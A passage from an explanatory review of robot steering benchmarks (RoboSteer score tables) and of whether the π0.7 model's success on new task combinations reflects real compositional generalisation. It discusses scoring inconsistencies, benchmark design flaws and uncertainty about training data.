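F measures how much the generated movements differ from recorded human ones, and D measures how poorly a movement matches its input. A model called GEM has an F of 0.387 and a D of 1.284, which give it a basic quality of 114. The steering score multiplies the basic quality by a number between 0 and 1 for each level, which measures how fully the robot carried out that level's requests. A model with a basic quality of 100 that fulfilled 60% at the first level and 30% at the second would score 60 after the first level and 18 after the second.

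| Text input | Basic quality | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 114.1 | 68.4 | 16.1 | 42.1 |
| LoM | 104.6 | 66.3 | 16.8 | 39.3 |
| MotionCraft | 114.9 | 64.0 | 22.7 | 40.7 |
| TextOp | 82.7 | 43.5 | 20.4 | 31.1 |
| UniAct | 102.4 | 58.0 | 12.8 | 37.1 |
| UH-1 | 96.6 | 49.0 | 18.5 | 38.2 |

Adding a constraint lowered the score by 53% to 78%. TextOp had the worst basic quality but the second-best score at level 2, so a model that produces good movements isn't necessarily easy to steer. Keeping one part of the body still was the hardest constraint. For example, a model that has learned walking as a single pattern may be unable to control the arms separately when told to "walk without moving your arms".

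Every model scored higher at level 3 than at level 2. The printed formula can't produce this result if all its factors come from the same tasks, because multiplying a score by a number between 0 and 1 can't increase it. Each level may have its own set of tasks, or the calculation may differ from the printed formula. The requests at level 3 also follow one another in time, so a robot may never have to satisfy two of them at once. The rise from level 2 to level 3 is not evidence for Gao and colleagues' conclusion that current models struggle to satisfy several requests together, though that conclusion may well be true.

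A model could also appear to follow some of the constraints while ignoring them. The benchmark asks for double speed when the original movement was fairly slow for its type, and for half speed when it was fairly fast. A model that always moved at an average speed would therefore tend to change speed in the requested direction in both cases. The tasks about the size of a movement have the same design. Asking for both changes to every movement and comparing the two results would solve this.

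RoboSteer provides little information about training with rewards. Only one model, BFM-Zero, is described as learning general behaviour through reinforcement learning. It received trajectories instead of text and has scores only for the first level.

### Was the combination new?

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain which tasks were in π0.7's training data. They didn't deliberately collect data for the new tasks, but the training set may include similar skills under another label or as part of something else. They argue that "remixing" familiar skills is what compositional generalisation means, and that the practical benefit is the same either way.

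The air fryer illustrates the difficulty. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some related recordings in DROID, a public dataset. Loading a sweet potato into the air fryer would be a good case of recombination if those were the only relevant examples, because the training data would then contain some parts of the task but not the whole. However, the search may have missed others, since it could only find examples that someone thought to look for. The model may also have learned from videos of people, and its language model had already learned about kitchens from the web.

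Uncertainty about which tasks are new can change the result considerably. Suppose a robot succeeds at 90% of familiar tasks, and its developers report a 70% success rate on tasks they believe are new. If 30% of those tasks were actually familiar, the robot's success rate on the truly new ones would be about 61%. If half were familiar, it would be 50%.

If an agent's training set is unknown, evaluators can't tell how many combinations it needs to see before it starts to generalise. When two agents get different scores, the higher-scoring one may be better at combining instructions, or it may have trained on more of the tested combinations. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the agent may never have learned one of the instructions being combined.

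Edit tests avoid this problem because their results are informative even if the agent has seen both instructions before. For example, "Reverse Bussing" would be informative even if a few robots in the training data had put dishes in the bin. Anyone with enough access to a large agent can run such a test with two opposite instructions. The earlier robots failed many of these tests and the large agents have passed some, but none of the evaluations changed one item in a list of strategies and checked the effect on the others.

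It is easier to confirm that a combination is new when the training records reliably identify one of its parts. Physical Intelligence's records show which robot made each recording, so the company knew it had collected no laundry-folding data with one pair of heavy industrial arms. π0.7 folded a shirt with those arms in 80% of attempts. Ten expert human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with them, succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. This is better evidence of recombination than the air fryer result, but it tested a new combination of task and robot rather than of two instructions.

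Another solution is to invent meanings that no training set could contain, much as *RTFM* invents new rules for each episode. Researchers could test a large agent this way by making up names for two ways of moving and two places to put an object, teaching it three of the four pairings, and asking for the fourth. The agent might know how to make every movement, but it couldn't have practised that combination of words.
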